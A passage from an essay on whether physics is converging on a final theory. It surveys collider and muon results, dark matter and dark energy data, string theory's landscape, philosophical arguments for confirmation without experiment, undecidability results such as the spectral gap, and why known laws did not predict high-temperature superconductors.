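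The science writer John Horgan made the opposite prediction. In 2002 he bet the string theorist Michio Kaku that by 2020 nobody would have won a Nobel Prize for work on string theory or any other unified theory of all the forces. Each put up $1,000 for charity, and Horgan won. The 2020 physics prize went to Roger Penrose, Reinhard Genzel and Andrea Ghez for work on black holes. In *Steven Weinberg's Pointless Final Theory* (2025), Horgan writes that string theory appears to be a dead end.

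The bet is evidence of slow progress but of little else, because Nobel committees usually wait for experimental confirmation, which took 48 years for the Higgs boson. Michelson's and Hawking's mistakes show that eminent physicists can badly misjudge how close a final theory is. That is a reason to distrust anyone who announces one, but it does not show that no final theory exists.

### The collider and the muon

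Physicists measure disagreements between theory and experiment in standard deviations (σ). If the theory is right, chance alone produces a disagreement of at least 3σ about once in 370 tries, and one of at least 5σ about once in 1.7 million. Particle physicists normally claim a discovery only at 5σ, because many smaller signals have disappeared. In 2015, for example, both general-purpose experiments at the Large Hadron Collider saw hints of a new particle with a mass of 750 GeV. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers about it before the signal disappeared in 2016 as more data came in.

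A result with a high σ can still come from a mistake in the measurement. In 2022 physicists at Fermilab reported a mass for the W particle that was 7σ from the Standard Model's prediction. Two years later a collider experiment of similar precision measured a value that agreed with the prediction.

The Large Hadron Collider has not found any fundamental particle beyond the Standard Model. Many theorists had expected it to find supersymmetric particles, heavier partners of the known ones that would explain why the Higgs boson is so light. Searches have ruled out some of these particles up to masses of about 2,000 GeV. The Higgs behaves as predicted. ATLAS, one of the collider's two general-purpose experiments, combined 26 measurements of how the particle forms and decays. The overall rate was within 1% of the prediction, with an uncertainty of about 5%. The strengths of its main interactions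 also agreed with predictions, within uncertainties of 4% to 10%, so deviations of a few per cent are still possible.

No result at the collider so far requires new laws of physics. The main surviving anomaly involves B mesons, short-lived particles that contain a bottom quark. About once in a million times, one kind of B meson decays into a lighter meson and two muons. According to Space Daily's *At CERN's Large Hadron Collider, physicists examined a dataset* (2026), an analysis of data from about 650 billion B-meson decays still disagrees with the Standard Model, as earlier ones have for a decade. The disagreement is below 5σ, and effects of the strong force that are hard to calculate might explain it. A related anomaly reached 3.1σ in 2021 and vanished the next year, when physicists found that they had misidentified some particles. Feldman's *LHCb finds evidence for a one-in-10-billion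 B-meson decay* (2026) reports on a far rarer decay that further constrains new physics.

Until recently the muon looked like a better prospect. The muon is a heavier relative of the electron and acts as a tiny magnet, whose strength is given by a number *g*. Paul Dirac's 1928 equation gives exactly 2. Short-lived "virtual" particles around the muon raise this slightly, and the fractional excess, *a* = (*g* − 2)/2, depends on every kind of particle that exists, including undiscovered ones. In most models, an unknown particle of mass *M* changes *a* in proportion to *m*²/*M*², where *m* is the mass of the muon or electron. This makes the muon about 43,000 times as sensitive to such particles as the electron is.

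Fermilab's Muon g-2 experiment stored muons in a magnetic ring and measured how fast their spins turned relative to their direction of travel. Its first result, in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.46 ppm* (2021), was 3.3σ above the prediction of the time. The final one, announced in June 2025, has an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion, which is like measuring a kilometre to an eighth of a millimetre. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2026), in *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*, compare the world average with the revised prediction:

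| | Value of a | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | 0.001165920715 | 0.000000000145 |
| Predicted in 2025 | 0.00116592033 | 0.00000000062 |

The measurement and the newer prediction are only 0.6σ apart. The same measurement is almost 6σ higher than the prediction physicists recommended in 2020, which was 0.00116591810.

The measured value hardly moved, so the change came from the theory. The hardest part of the prediction is the effect of virtual particles that interact through the strong force. In 2020 theorists inferred this effect from experiments that collide electrons with their antiparticles, positrons. In 2025 they instead used lattice calculations, in which supercomputers solve the equations of the strong force on a grid of points. *Precision Muon Physics* (2026) gives the older estimate as 6931 and the newer one as 7132, in units of 10^-11. This increase removed most of the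 gap.

The two methods should give the same result but do not. *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD* (Beltran, Conigli and colleagues, 2026) found a 4.6σ disagreement between its lattice calculation of a smaller, related effect and the collision data, excluding data from the newest experiment, CMD-3. CMD-3 also disagrees with the earlier collision experiments. *Lepton Magnetic Moments* (2026) argues that a correction for mixing between photons and rho mesons would largely remove the conflict. The muon results therefore do not require new laws, but the agreement between measurement and prediction will remain provisional until somebody explains the older data. The measurement is also 4.3 times as precise as the prediction, so new particles could still have a small effect within the theoretical uncertainty.

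### Neutrinos and dark matter

Neutrinos do require a change to the Standard Model, which originally gave them no mass. In 1998 Super-Kamiokande found that they switch between types as they travel, which happens only if the types are mixtures of states with different masses. The rate of switching implies that the heaviest neutrino has a mass of at least 0.05 eV, about a ten-millionth of the electron's. KATRIN, a German experiment that measures neutrino mass directly, has set an upper limit of 0.45 eV. *Reanalyzing DESI DR1* (2026) reports evidence from the distribution of galaxies that two neutrinos are light and one is heavier, though such conclusions depend on assumptions about how the universe expands.

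Physicists know two simple ways to add neutrino masses to the Standard Model. One gives each neutrino a partner that feels none of the model's forces, so that neutrinos get their mass from the Higgs field as electrons do. The other adds an interaction that Weinberg wrote down in 1979, which gives a mass of roughly v²/M, where v is the strength of the Higgs field (246 GeV) and M is the energy at which unknown physics sets in. A neutrino mass of 0.05 eV then puts M at about 10^15 GeV. In Weinberg's version neutrinos are their own antiparticles, which would allow a rare kind of radioactive decay that experiments have looked for but not yet found. Both additions fit within quantum field theory, so neutrino masses show that the original Standard Model is incomplete, but not that its framework is wrong.

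Dark matter probably requires new laws too, but the evidence for it is entirely gravitational. Stars orbit too fast for the visible matter in their galaxies to hold them, and clusters of galaxies bend light more than their visible matter could. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) gives the energy content of the universe as 4.9% ordinary matter, 26.8% dark matter and 68.3% dark energy. Nobody has detected dark matter directly (Berkeley Lab, 2026), despite decades of searches with ever larger underground detectors.

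No particle in the Standard Model has the right properties to be dark matter. An undiscovered particle would mean that the Standard Model is incomplete, while a different law of gravity would mean that general relativity is. Colliding clusters of galaxies favour a particle, because in some of them most of the mass lies away from the hot gas, which is most of their ordinary matter. Black holes from the first second after the Big Bang might also explain dark matter without any new particle, though something unusual would have had to produce them. The evidence gives little guidance about which new law to look for. Candidates for dark matter range from particles lighter than 10^-20 eV to black holes heavier than mountains.

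### Is dark energy changing?

Dark energy is whatever makes the expansion of the universe speed up. The simplest candidate is a cosmological constant, a fixed amount of energy in every cubic metre of empty space. Einstein's equations already allow one, so constant dark energy needs no new law. Nobody can explain its value, though.

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, maps galaxies to test whether dark energy is constant. Because of sound waves in the early universe, galaxies today are slightly more likely than chance to be about 490 million light-years apart. How large this separation looks at different distances from Earth shows how fast the universe was expanding at different times. Researchers combine the results with measurements of the cosmic microwave background, light left over from the early universe, and of supernovae, exploding stars whose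 brightness shows how far away they are.

They describe dark energy by the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, w, which is exactly −1 for a cosmological constant. To allow for change they usually write

w(a) = w₀ + w_a(1 − a)

where a is the size of the universe relative to today. A cosmological constant has w₀ = −1 and w_a = 0. *Supernovae Unite* (2026), which combines 2,884 supernovae with other data, finds w₀ = −0.86 and w_a = −0.60. With those values, w passed −1 when the universe was about 77% of its present size, some 3.5 billion years ago. Dark energy would have become denser until then and thinned out by about 5% since.

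Several other teams have tested whether dark energy changes over time. Their papers are *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2026), *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (Abbott, Adamow and colleagues, 2026) and *TDCOSMO 2026* (Wong, 2026), which adds observations of galaxies that bend the light of objects behind them. The table compares their results with DESI's announcement, as reported by Berkeley Lab (2025).

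| Source | Data | Preference for changing dark energy |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab | DESI's first three years, with various other data | 2.8σ to 4.2σ |
| Wang and colleagues | DESI, microwave background and three sets of supernovae | 2.1σ to 3.7σ |
| Abbott and colleagues | Dark Energy Survey alone | 2.2σ |
| Abbott and colleagues | The same, with DESI and microwave background | 3.0σ |
| Abbott and colleagues | All of these without supernovae | 2.6σ |
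| Wong | DESI, supernovae and light-bending galaxies | 2.3σ to 2.5σ |
| *Supernovae Unite* | Supernovae, both galaxy surveys and microwave background | 3.1σ or 3.3σ, depending on the method |

All of these favour a change, but none reaches 5σ, and they overlap too much to count as independent confirmations. The highest figure, 4.2σ, relied on supernovae from the Dark Energy Survey, a separate project in Chile, and Wang and colleagues report that recalibrating the supernova data reduced it to 3.2σ. *Supernovae Unite* finds only a weak preference for the changing model with a Bayesian method, which penalizes that model for having two extra adjustable numbers.

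Cosmologists disagree about DESI's result. Schilling quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as very convinced by it. George Efstathiou of Cambridge is just as sure that the team has misinterpreted its data. DESI has finished its original survey, with more than 47 million galaxies and quasars, and expects the first dark-energy results from the full dataset in 2027. Those results may not settle the disagreement. *Testing ΛCDM versus dynamical dark energy in one year* (2026) cites a projection that even an extended DESI survey combined with the microwave background would reach only 3.9σ, so a discovery would still depend on supernova data.

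Dark energy does not yet require new laws of physics, but a confirmed change in it would, and would also affect how much of the universe a civilization could reach. Abbott and colleagues note that w cannot cross −1 in the simplest models, in which a single field fills space and slowly loses energy. A crossing would suggest something more complicated, such as a force between dark energy and dark matter or a change to general relativity.

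### String theory and its many solutions

Neutrinos and dark matter show that today's theories are incomplete, but neither provides much evidence about what should replace them. Much of the case that physics is converging on one theory therefore depends on mathematics, above all string theory.

String theory replaces point particles with tiny vibrating strings. Different vibrations appear as different particles, and one of them always has the properties of the graviton, the particle that would carry gravity, so string theory necessarily includes gravity. Its best-understood versions need ten dimensions, nine of space and one of time. By 1985 physicists had five consistent versions, and ten years later Edward Witten and others found strong evidence that all five are limits of a single theory.

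String theory has no adjustable dimensionless constants, which are numbers that don't depend on the choice of units, such as the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's (about 1,836). The Standard Model has about 19 numbers that must be measured, and at least 26 when it is extended to give neutrinos mass. String theory has only a basic length, which sets the units. Even the strength of the interaction between strings depends on the value of a field, so physicists can't choose it. By Weinberg's test of rigidity, this is about as good as a theory could be.

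The trouble with string theory is that its equations have a huge number of solutions. Six of the nine dimensions of space must be curled up too small to see, and their shape determines which particles exist and how heavy they are. Fields can also wind through the holes in the shape in different amounts. In 2000 Raphael Bousso and Joseph Polchinski pointed out how quickly the possibilities multiply. If there are 500 such windings and each can take ten values, there are 10^500 combinations. The often-quoted size of the "landscape" of solutions comes from estimates like this. Nobody has yet found a solution that reproduces all the particles and constants we observe.

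The landscape might at least explain why dark energy is so weak. Simple estimates from quantum theory make the energy of empty space up to 10^120 times too large. In 1987 Weinberg argued that if this energy varies from one region of the universe to another, observers will exist only in regions where it is small enough for galaxies to form. His argument set an upper limit of a few hundred times the present density of matter and gave no reason to expect exactly zero. In 1998 astronomers found dark energy with about twice the density of matter. This was a success for the argument, since most theorists had expected zero. But the argument works for any theory in which the energy of empty space varies, and nobody has observed a region where it is different. In Scientific American's *Nobel Laureate Steven Weinberg Still Dreams of Final Theory*, Weinberg said that this kind of reasoning is just common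 sense if the constants differ between "different big bangs", and otherwise does not apply.

If the constants are local accidents, a final theory would explain less than physicists once hoped. In 1596 Kepler tried to derive the sizes of the planets' orbits from geometry, by fitting the five regular solids between them. The sizes can't be derived this way, because Newton's laws allow planets to orbit at any distance and the actual distances depend on how the solar system formed. The mass of the electron might be a similar accident. The equations of string theory could still be final, meaning that they hold everywhere and nothing deeper explains them, but the Standard Model would describe only local conditions.

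Measuring those conditions might not be enough to identify our solution. Suppose physicists knew 26 constants to ten digits each, far better than they know most of them now. If the constants are spread fairly evenly across solutions, that would rule out all but one in 10^260, leaving 10^240 of the 10^500 solutions. Any limit on technology that depends on the constants, such as the energy released by fusing hydrogen, would still have to come from measurement.

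The landscape may also be smaller than these estimates suggest. Cumrun Vafa and others conjectured in 2018 that string theory does not allow stable positive dark energy, so dark energy would have to change over time. If they are right, DESI's results bear on string theory, and a true cosmological constant would be evidence against it. String theorists disagree about the conjecture, and the simplest models that satisfy it do not let w cross −1 either.

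### Could consistency alone lead to strings?

Some recent work supports string theory's claim to be the only option from another direction. Clifford Cheung, Grant Remmen and colleagues begin with general conditions on how particles scatter off one another, without assuming that strings exist, and ask which formulas satisfy them. The formulas are scattering amplitudes, which give the probabilities of the possible outcomes of a collision. The first known string amplitude, which Gabriele Veneziano found in 1968 before anyone connected it with strings, is in simplified units

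A(s,t) = Γ(−s)Γ(−t) / Γ(−s−t)

where s is the square of the collision energy, t depends on the angle at which the particles scatter, and Γ extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. Γ(−s) becomes infinite when s is 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each infinity corresponds to a particle that the collision can produce, so the squares of the particles' masses are evenly spaced, rather like the harmonics of a violin string. When s and t both reach such values, the two infinities on top would coincide, which a physical amplitude does not allow. The bottom of the fraction also becomes infinite there and cancels one of them. Elsewhere, the same factor makes the amplitude zero.

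In *Strings from Almost Nothing* (2025), Cheung, Remmen, Francesco Sciotti and Michele Tarquini derive string amplitudes from two main assumptions: that the amplitude falls faster than any power of the energy in very energetic collisions, and that it has no more zeros than it needs to cancel the unwanted infinities. They also make standard assumptions, such as agreement with relativity, and use an approximation that holds when interactions are weak. Cheung, Remmen and Aaron Hillman had obtained the evenly spaced pattern of masses from related conditions in 2024.

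It is striking that so few assumptions lead to strings, but both main assumptions are open to question. Nobody has measured collisions at the energies where the first would matter, and a theory of gravity without strings might violate it. The second is closer to a demand for simplicity than to a law of nature. Cheung and Remmen had earlier found other amplitudes, with different patterns of masses, that pass many of the usual consistency tests. The result also does not identify which solution in the landscape describes our universe. If the assumptions hold, it strengthens the claim that strings are the only option, and experiments would have to show whether they do hold.

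### Confidence without experiments

The philosopher Richard Dawid argues in *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013) that physicists can have good reasons to trust a theory before any experiment tests it. The reasons are that they have searched hard for alternatives and found none, that the theory explains things it was not designed to explain, and that earlier theories with similar support later passed their tests. His favourite example of the third is the Higgs boson, discovered in 2012, which most particle physicists had long expected to find. Dawid calls this kind of support "confirmation", by which he means that it makes a theory more probable without proving it.

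In 2015 Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger showed mathematically that failing to find alternatives can raise a theory's probability. Suppose physicists think there is a 50% chance that string theory is the only theory that meets all their requirements, and a 50% chance that nine others do as well. If exactly one of these theories is true and each is equally likely to be, string theory begins with a probability of 55%. Physicists then search for decades and find no rival. If they had a 90% chance of finding one had any existed, the probability of string theory rises to 92%. If they had only a 10% chance, it rises to 57%.

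So the argument is valid, but its strength depends on how good physicists are at thinking of alternatives, and their record is not encouraging. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that their successors later accepted. For two centuries after Newton, nobody proposed that gravity is the curvature of space and time, although the evidence for Newton's theory fitted that idea just as well. Dawid can reply that string theory must satisfy far stricter conditions than Newton's theory did, which should leave fewer rivals. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many fewer.

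String theory also has rivals, though none is complete. Weinberg named one, asymptotic safety, the idea that gravity's strength levels off at very high energies. In 2009 Mikhail Shaposhnikov and Christof Wetterich used this idea, and the assumption that no new particles exist below the Planck energy, to predict a Higgs mass of about 126 GeV. The measured value is 125 GeV. One correct prediction does not establish asymptotic safety, but string theory has made no comparable prediction.

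Dawid's argument from past success depends on which cases one counts. Particle physicists were right about the Higgs, but many of them were just as confident, for similar theoretical reasons, that the Large Hadron Collider would find supersymmetric particles, and it has not. A fair estimate of how often such confidence turns out to be right would have to include both cases.

Weinberg set a more demanding standard, that a theory must give the right particle masses and force strengths. He told Horgan in 1995 that string theory could meet it without anyone ever seeing a string, just as physicists had accepted atoms long before anyone could make pictures of them. But the standard is still a test against experiment, and string theory has not passed it. If the landscape is real, even a correct string theory might never predict these masses and strengths.

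## Would the final laws tell us what can be built?

There is a strong case that a final theory of physics could exist but leave many of its own consequences unknown. People who doubt that a final theory would tell us everything often confuse this claim with the claim that logic makes such a theory impossible, for which the arguments are weak. The possibility of unknown consequences also matters more for technology, because the limits on what can be built are consequences that someone has to work out from the laws.

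### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that certain sets of axioms can never settle every question about whole numbers. Barrow's *Gödel and Physics* lists three conditions for the theorem to apply: the axioms must be finitely specified, free of contradictions, and rich enough for ordinary arithmetic.

Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, which turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He then constructed a sentence, called G, that amounts to "no proof of G follows from these axioms". If the axioms proved G, they would also prove that a proof of G exists, and so contradict themselves. If they don't contradict themselves, G has no proof, which is what it states, so G is true. Adding G as an axiom doesn't help, because the larger set of axioms has its own sentence of this kind.

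Gödel's theorem applies only to systems with enough arithmetic. Barrow notes that arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is complete, meaning that its axioms settle every question one can ask in it, and so is Euclid's geometry. The actual laws of physics are probably not that simple, because people build computers that multiply, and the laws must be rich enough to describe machines that do arithmetic. This counts against a common reply, reported in *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and universal physics theories* (2019), that the mathematics in physics is too simple for the theorem to apply.

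### Does logic forbid a final theory?

Hawking (2002), in *Godel and the End of Physics*, used Godel's theorem to explain why he had given up hope of a complete theory. He argued that a physical theory is a mathematical model, so if some mathematical results cannot be proved, some physical problems have no predictable answer. His example was whether an even number of wooden blocks can always be divided into two piles that cannot be arranged in rectangles, meaning that each pile has a prime number of blocks. For 100 blocks, trial and error gives 47 and 53. Only the general claim about every even number might be unprovable, and Hawking said this was not the kind of unpredictability he meant.

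Hawking meant that physicists and their models are part of the universe they describe, so a physical theory refers to itself, much as Gödel's sentence G does. Storing a model takes particles, which have energy, and too much energy in one place forms a black hole, so no model inside the universe can contain unlimited detail. This is a good argument that nobody could store a perfect description of the universe's present state, but it does not show that the laws are too long to write down. Hawking offered the link with Gödel only as an analogy.

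Faizal, Shabir and Khan (2024), in *Implications of Tarski's Undefinability Theorem on the Theory of Everything*, rely on a related theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski. It shows that no consistent system rich enough for arithmetic can contain a formula that picks out exactly its own true sentences, because one could use the formula to write "this sentence is not true". Faizal, Shabir and Khan propose ten axioms for a final theory, require it to define all scientific truth internally, and conclude that no theory based on computation alone can do so. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, add Gödel's theorem and one by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. They conclude that a wholly algorithmic final theory is impossible, and propose adding a "Meta-Theory of Everything" containing truths that no computation can derive.

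These papers set a far higher standard for a final theory than physics needs. The theory has to state the fundamental laws, but it doesn't need a formula that defines truth to predict what an electron will do. The 2025 paper also misapplies Chaitin's theorem, which shows that a set of axioms cannot prove that any particular string of digits is more complex than a certain level. The paper treats every sufficiently complex statement as undecidable, but the statement that a random billion-digit number equals itself is very complex and trivial to prove.

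Both papers also rely on an argument by the philosopher John Lucas and by Penrose that human minds can see that G is true although no algorithm can prove it. But we can see that G is true only if we know that the axioms are consistent. That G is true if the axioms are consistent can already be proved from the axioms, so the human mathematician has no clear advantage.

*Provability vs. Execution* (Redden, 2025) gives a simple reply to the 2025 paper using John Conway's Game of Life. Life is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that all follow the same rules. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. These rules are the complete laws of the Life universe. They have no exceptions, and nothing deeper within that universe explains them.

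Yet some questions about Life are undecidable. People have built working computers out of Life patterns, so any question that is undecidable for computers is undecidable for Life too. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a program H could. We could then write a second program, D, that takes any program's code and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own code. D then does the opposite, running for ever if H's answer is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs for ever". So when D is given its own code, H's answer about D is wrong either way.

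Redden argues that undecidability limits what an observer can prove about the Game of Life, but the rules still determine everything that happens in it. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and universal physics theories* infers that an incomplete physical theory must be non-deterministic. The Game of Life counts against this inference because it is entirely deterministic despite its undecidability.

Dyson hoped that physics was inexhaustible and once used Gödel's theorem to argue that it was. *The Relativity of Existence* (2012) recounts that he later conceded the point to the logician Solomon Feferman. The equations of physics cannot decide every statement of arithmetic, but the theorem does not settle whether they completely describe the physical world. Barrow likewise sees no reason for the theorem to hinder the search for the laws, though he expects it to limit what people can predict from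 them.

### A computer hidden in a material

Some questions about materials are undecidable too. A material's spectral gap is the difference in energy between its lowest-energy state and the next one up. A disturbance with less energy than the gap cannot excite the material, but if there is no gap, an arbitrarily weak disturbance can. Many of a material's properties at low temperature depend on whether it has a gap.

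*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) proved that no general procedure can determine whether a material has a spectral gap, even if we know the forces between its particles exactly. The paper considers an infinite square grid of identical particles, each interacting only with its nearest neighbours, and shows how to choose the forces so that whether a gap exists depends on whether a computer program halts.

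1. **Store the program's run in the lowest state.** A program runs through time, but the lowest state of a material does not change. Richard Feynman found a way round this. With suitable forces, the lowest state is a quantum combination of every step of the run, with each step labelled by its time.
2. **Supply the input.** The input is a whole number, and its digits go into an angle that appears in the forces. The number 5 is 101 in binary, so the angle is 0.101 in binary, or five-eighths of a full turn. The stored run begins with a quantum algorithm that recovers the digits exactly.
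3. **Make halting cost energy.** An extra term in the forces raises the energy of any state in which the program has halted. The lowest energy therefore goes up if the program halts. But the increase is only about 1/T² for a run of T steps, and a larger grid holds a longer run, so on its own the increase fades to nothing as the grid grows.
4. **Run many copies.** The mathematician Raphael Robinson designed a set of tiles that cover the plane only in patterns that never repeat. The patterns contain squares whose sizes are the powers of four. Cubitt and colleagues put a copy of the run along one edge of each square. If the program halts, every square large enough for it to finish adds a little energy. The number of such squares grows with the area, so the total grows without limit. If it never halts, a fixed correction keeps the total just below zero.
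5. **Turn the energy into a gap.** They combine this system with a well-understood one that has no gap, and allow each particle one extra state. When every particle is in its extra state, the energy is exactly zero. If the program halts, everything else has an energy of at least one unit, so there is a gap. If it doesn't, the gapless system's closely spaced energies begin at or below zero, and there is none.

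The material therefore has a gap exactly when the program halts, so a general method for determining whether a material has a gap would solve the halting problem. Cubitt and colleagues also show that for any consistent set of axioms for mathematics that a computer could list, there are particular materials for which nobody could prove from those axioms whether a gap exists. The forces are given in the problem, so the difficulty doesn't come from a missing law of physics.

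### Why real samples escape

The proof applies only to infinite materials. A finite grid of such particles has a finite list of energies, so a finite calculation gives the difference between the lowest two. That calculation may still be too long to carry out. For 300 particles with two states each, the full calculation uses a table with 2^300 rows, or about 2 × 10^90, which is more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

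Physicists usually avoid this problem by calculating small samples and extrapolating to large ones. Cubitt and colleagues show that extrapolation must sometimes fail. Some of their materials look gapless at every size up to a threshold, where a gap of one unit appears. No general method can calculate that threshold from the forces. It might be a thousand particles across, or it might be wider than the observable universe, in which case the undecidable answer would make no difference to an engineer.

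The materials in the proof are also highly artificial, and at least some are very delicate. In 2020 Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and two others extended the result to chains of particles. Chains have no equivalent of Robinson's tiles, so markers divide them into segments, and a tiny energy reward makes segments of the right length form. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, found that an arbitrarily small extra energy at each marker makes the question decidable. The reward for a segment of w particles is at most 2^(−2^w) units, or about 5 × 10^-20 for six particles. An extra energy of 10^-15 units would far exceed the reward for every longer segment, so checking a limited number of short chains would answer the question. No real material is free of flaws that small. Nobody knows whether the two-dimensional result is as fragile,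 though Castilla-Castellano and Lucia expect the rigid pattern of tiles to be harder to disrupt.

The result does not depend on a material's edges. Xu, Schötz and colleagues (2026) proved in *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* that the gap is still undecidable for an infinite chain with no ends. They also found a general method for computing upper limits on the gap. More computing brings these limits down towards the true value, but no general method can determine how close they are or produce lower limits that converge on that value.

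Xu and colleagues applied their method to the kagome magnet, a model in which tiny magnets sit on a lattice of triangles and hexagons. The mineral herbertsmithite comes close to this model. Large simulations in 2011 gave strong evidence of a gap, but later ones found signs that there is none, and the question is still open. Xu and colleagues proved that the gap is at most 0.94 times the strength of the interaction between neighbouring magnets, which still allows either answer. There is no evidence that this particular question is unanswerable, but it shows that knowing a system's equations can be of little help in working out how it behaves.

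### What can be built in a universe with known laws?

Life is a good test of what final laws reveal, because its laws are fully known. Some limits follow easily from them. A cell's next state depends only on itself and the cells touching it, so no influence can spread faster than one cell per step. It is harder to show that a pattern crossing empty space can move along a row at no more than half that speed. But the rules did not make it obvious what patterns could be built. In 1970 Conway, who had devised the rules, guessed that no finite pattern could grow for ever, and offered $50 to anyone who proved or disproved it. Within months Bill Gosper and colleagues at MIT disproved it by finding a "gun" that fires a small moving pattern every 30 steps without end.

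In *What Is Ultimately Possible in Physics?*, Wolfram (2009) thinks our universe is similar. He calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out its outcome is to follow every step. A single planet's orbit around a star is reducible, because a formula gives the planet's position a million years from now without tracing the orbits in between. Wolfram argues that even very simple rules often produce irreducible behaviour.

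Wolfram's example from technology is a wormhole, a tunnel between distant parts of space, large enough to see. Some simple feature of the final laws might show whether matter could ever form one. If not, we may have to check possible arrangements of matter one at a time. Finding one that works would settle the question, but in an infinite universe failures could never rule a wormhole out, because there would always be larger arrangements to try. Wolfram suggests that the question could therefore be formally undecidable.

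Wolfram's broader principle, that most complicated processes are equally sophisticated as computations, is a conjecture. Irreducibility also matters less to engineers than it might seem, because they rarely need exact outcomes. They can design a steam engine without tracking its molecules. Some laws also rule out whole classes of machine. Conservation of energy excludes every design for a perpetual-motion machine, including those nobody has thought of, and relativity's speed limit works in the same way. Wolfram accepts that there will always be "pockets of reducibility" like these. We can hope to calculate the limits that follow from such general laws, but where a limit depends on the best possible arrangement of parts, we may have to search for that arrangement.

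### More is different

Physicists who study solids and liquids reached a similar conclusion from experience, without any theorem about computers. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that anyone can therefore start from those laws and reconstruct the universe. In his view, each level of size and complexity has new properties, and finding them takes as much imagination as finding the laws did. Anderson later opposed the Superconducting Super Collider, but his position is compatible with Weinberg's grand reductionism, which never required anyone to actually deduce those properties from the fundamental laws.

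That deduction is hard partly because of broken symmetry, where a large system settles into a state less symmetrical than the laws that govern it. Anderson began with the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip and three hydrogen atoms at the base. Quantum mechanics lets the nitrogen pass through the base to the other side, which it does about 3 × 10^10 times a second. A state that doesn't change with time must combine both pyramids equally, so it is as symmetrical as the laws. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, also has a mirror image that is equivalent under the laws, but in practice the molecule never turns into its mirror image. In still larger systems, such as crystals, the broken symmetry can last longer than the age of the universe. Someone who looked only for symmetrical solutions of the equations would miss the states these larger systems settle into.

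Laughlin and Pines, in *The Theory of Everything*, made the argument more forcefully in 2000. They pointed out that we already have a theory of everything for air, water, rocks and people. It is the equation of ordinary quantum mechanics,

iħ ∂Ψ/∂t = HΨ

where Ψ is the wave function, which describes all the particles together, and H adds up their energies of motion and the electric energy of every pair. Apart from Planck's constant, it needs only the charges and masses of the electron and the atomic nuclei.

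The difficulty is the size of the wave function Ψ. If Ψ takes N numbers to store for one particle, it takes N^k for k particles. A coarse grid of 10 × 10 × 10 points needs 1,000 numbers for one particle and 10^30 for ten. Laughlin and Pines were too pessimistic, as a general claim, in concluding that no computer would ever solve the equation accurately for more than about ten particles. Approximate methods often give excellent results for far larger systems. A quantum computer could also represent Ψ without storing all those numbers, though finding the lowest-energy state would probably still be too hard in the worst cases.

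Laughlin and Pines also claimed that some behaviour of matter cannot be deduced from the equation. Their evidence includes the Josephson effect, which physicists can predict without the microscopic details, but those details may still produce it. Unlike Cartwright, who sees the laws of physics as a patchwork, Laughlin and Pines agree that the equation is correct for ordinary matter. They show convincingly that people usually learn what matter can do from experiments and find the deduction afterwards, if at all.

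### The superconductors nobody predicted

Superconductors carry electric current with no resistance. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered the effect in 1911, in mercury cooled to about 4 kelvin above absolute zero. Quantum mechanics supplied the necessary equations in the 1920s, but John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer did not explain the effect until 1957, a gap Anderson puts at 30 years. Their explanation was that vibrations of the crystal can bind electrons into pairs, which nobody had deduced from the equations before seeing a superconductor.

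Many physicists then used the new theory to estimate how warm a superconductor could be, and came to believe the limit was around 30 kelvin. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, working at IBM in Zurich, found superconductivity at about that temperature in a ceramic containing copper and oxygen, an unlikely material since most ceramics hardly conduct electricity. Within a year a related compound had reached 93 kelvin, warm enough to cool with liquid nitrogen, and by 1993 another had reached about 135 kelvin.

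The governing equation had not changed in 60 years. The supposed ceiling was wrong because it was based on one mechanism, and the equation allowed others that nobody had thought of. Laughlin and Pines wrote that no problem in physics at the time had received more attention with less success than these copper compounds, and physicists were still arguing about the mechanism decades later. *A new twist on graphene*, a 2022 interview with the physicists Pablo Jarillo-Herrero and Allan MacDonald, mentions a second family of high-temperature superconductors, based on iron, that was discovered in the 2000s. MacDonald had calculated that electrons would behave strangely in two sheets of carbon twisted by about one degree, but it took an experiment by Jarillo-Herrero's group to show that the sheets superconduct.

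Theorists sometimes predict a material's behaviour before experiments find it. In 2014 they calculated that a compound of hydrogen and sulphur would superconduct at about 200 kelvin under high pressure, and the next year a group in Mainz reported superconductivity in it at 203 kelvin and about 1.5 million atmospheres. The calculation worked because the compound superconducts by the mechanism that Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer had explained. Laughlin and Pines were therefore too pessimistic about deduction in general, but their point holds where nobody yet knows which mechanism to look for.

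There must be some highest temperature at which any material can superconduct at ordinary pressure. The laws that govern electrons and nuclei already determine it, but nobody knows what it is or which material would reach it. Experiments have shown only that it is at least as high as the current record. A final theory would probably not help, because physics at the Planck scale has almost as little effect on electrons in a solid as it has on ocean waves.

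## How much of technology do the known laws already govern?

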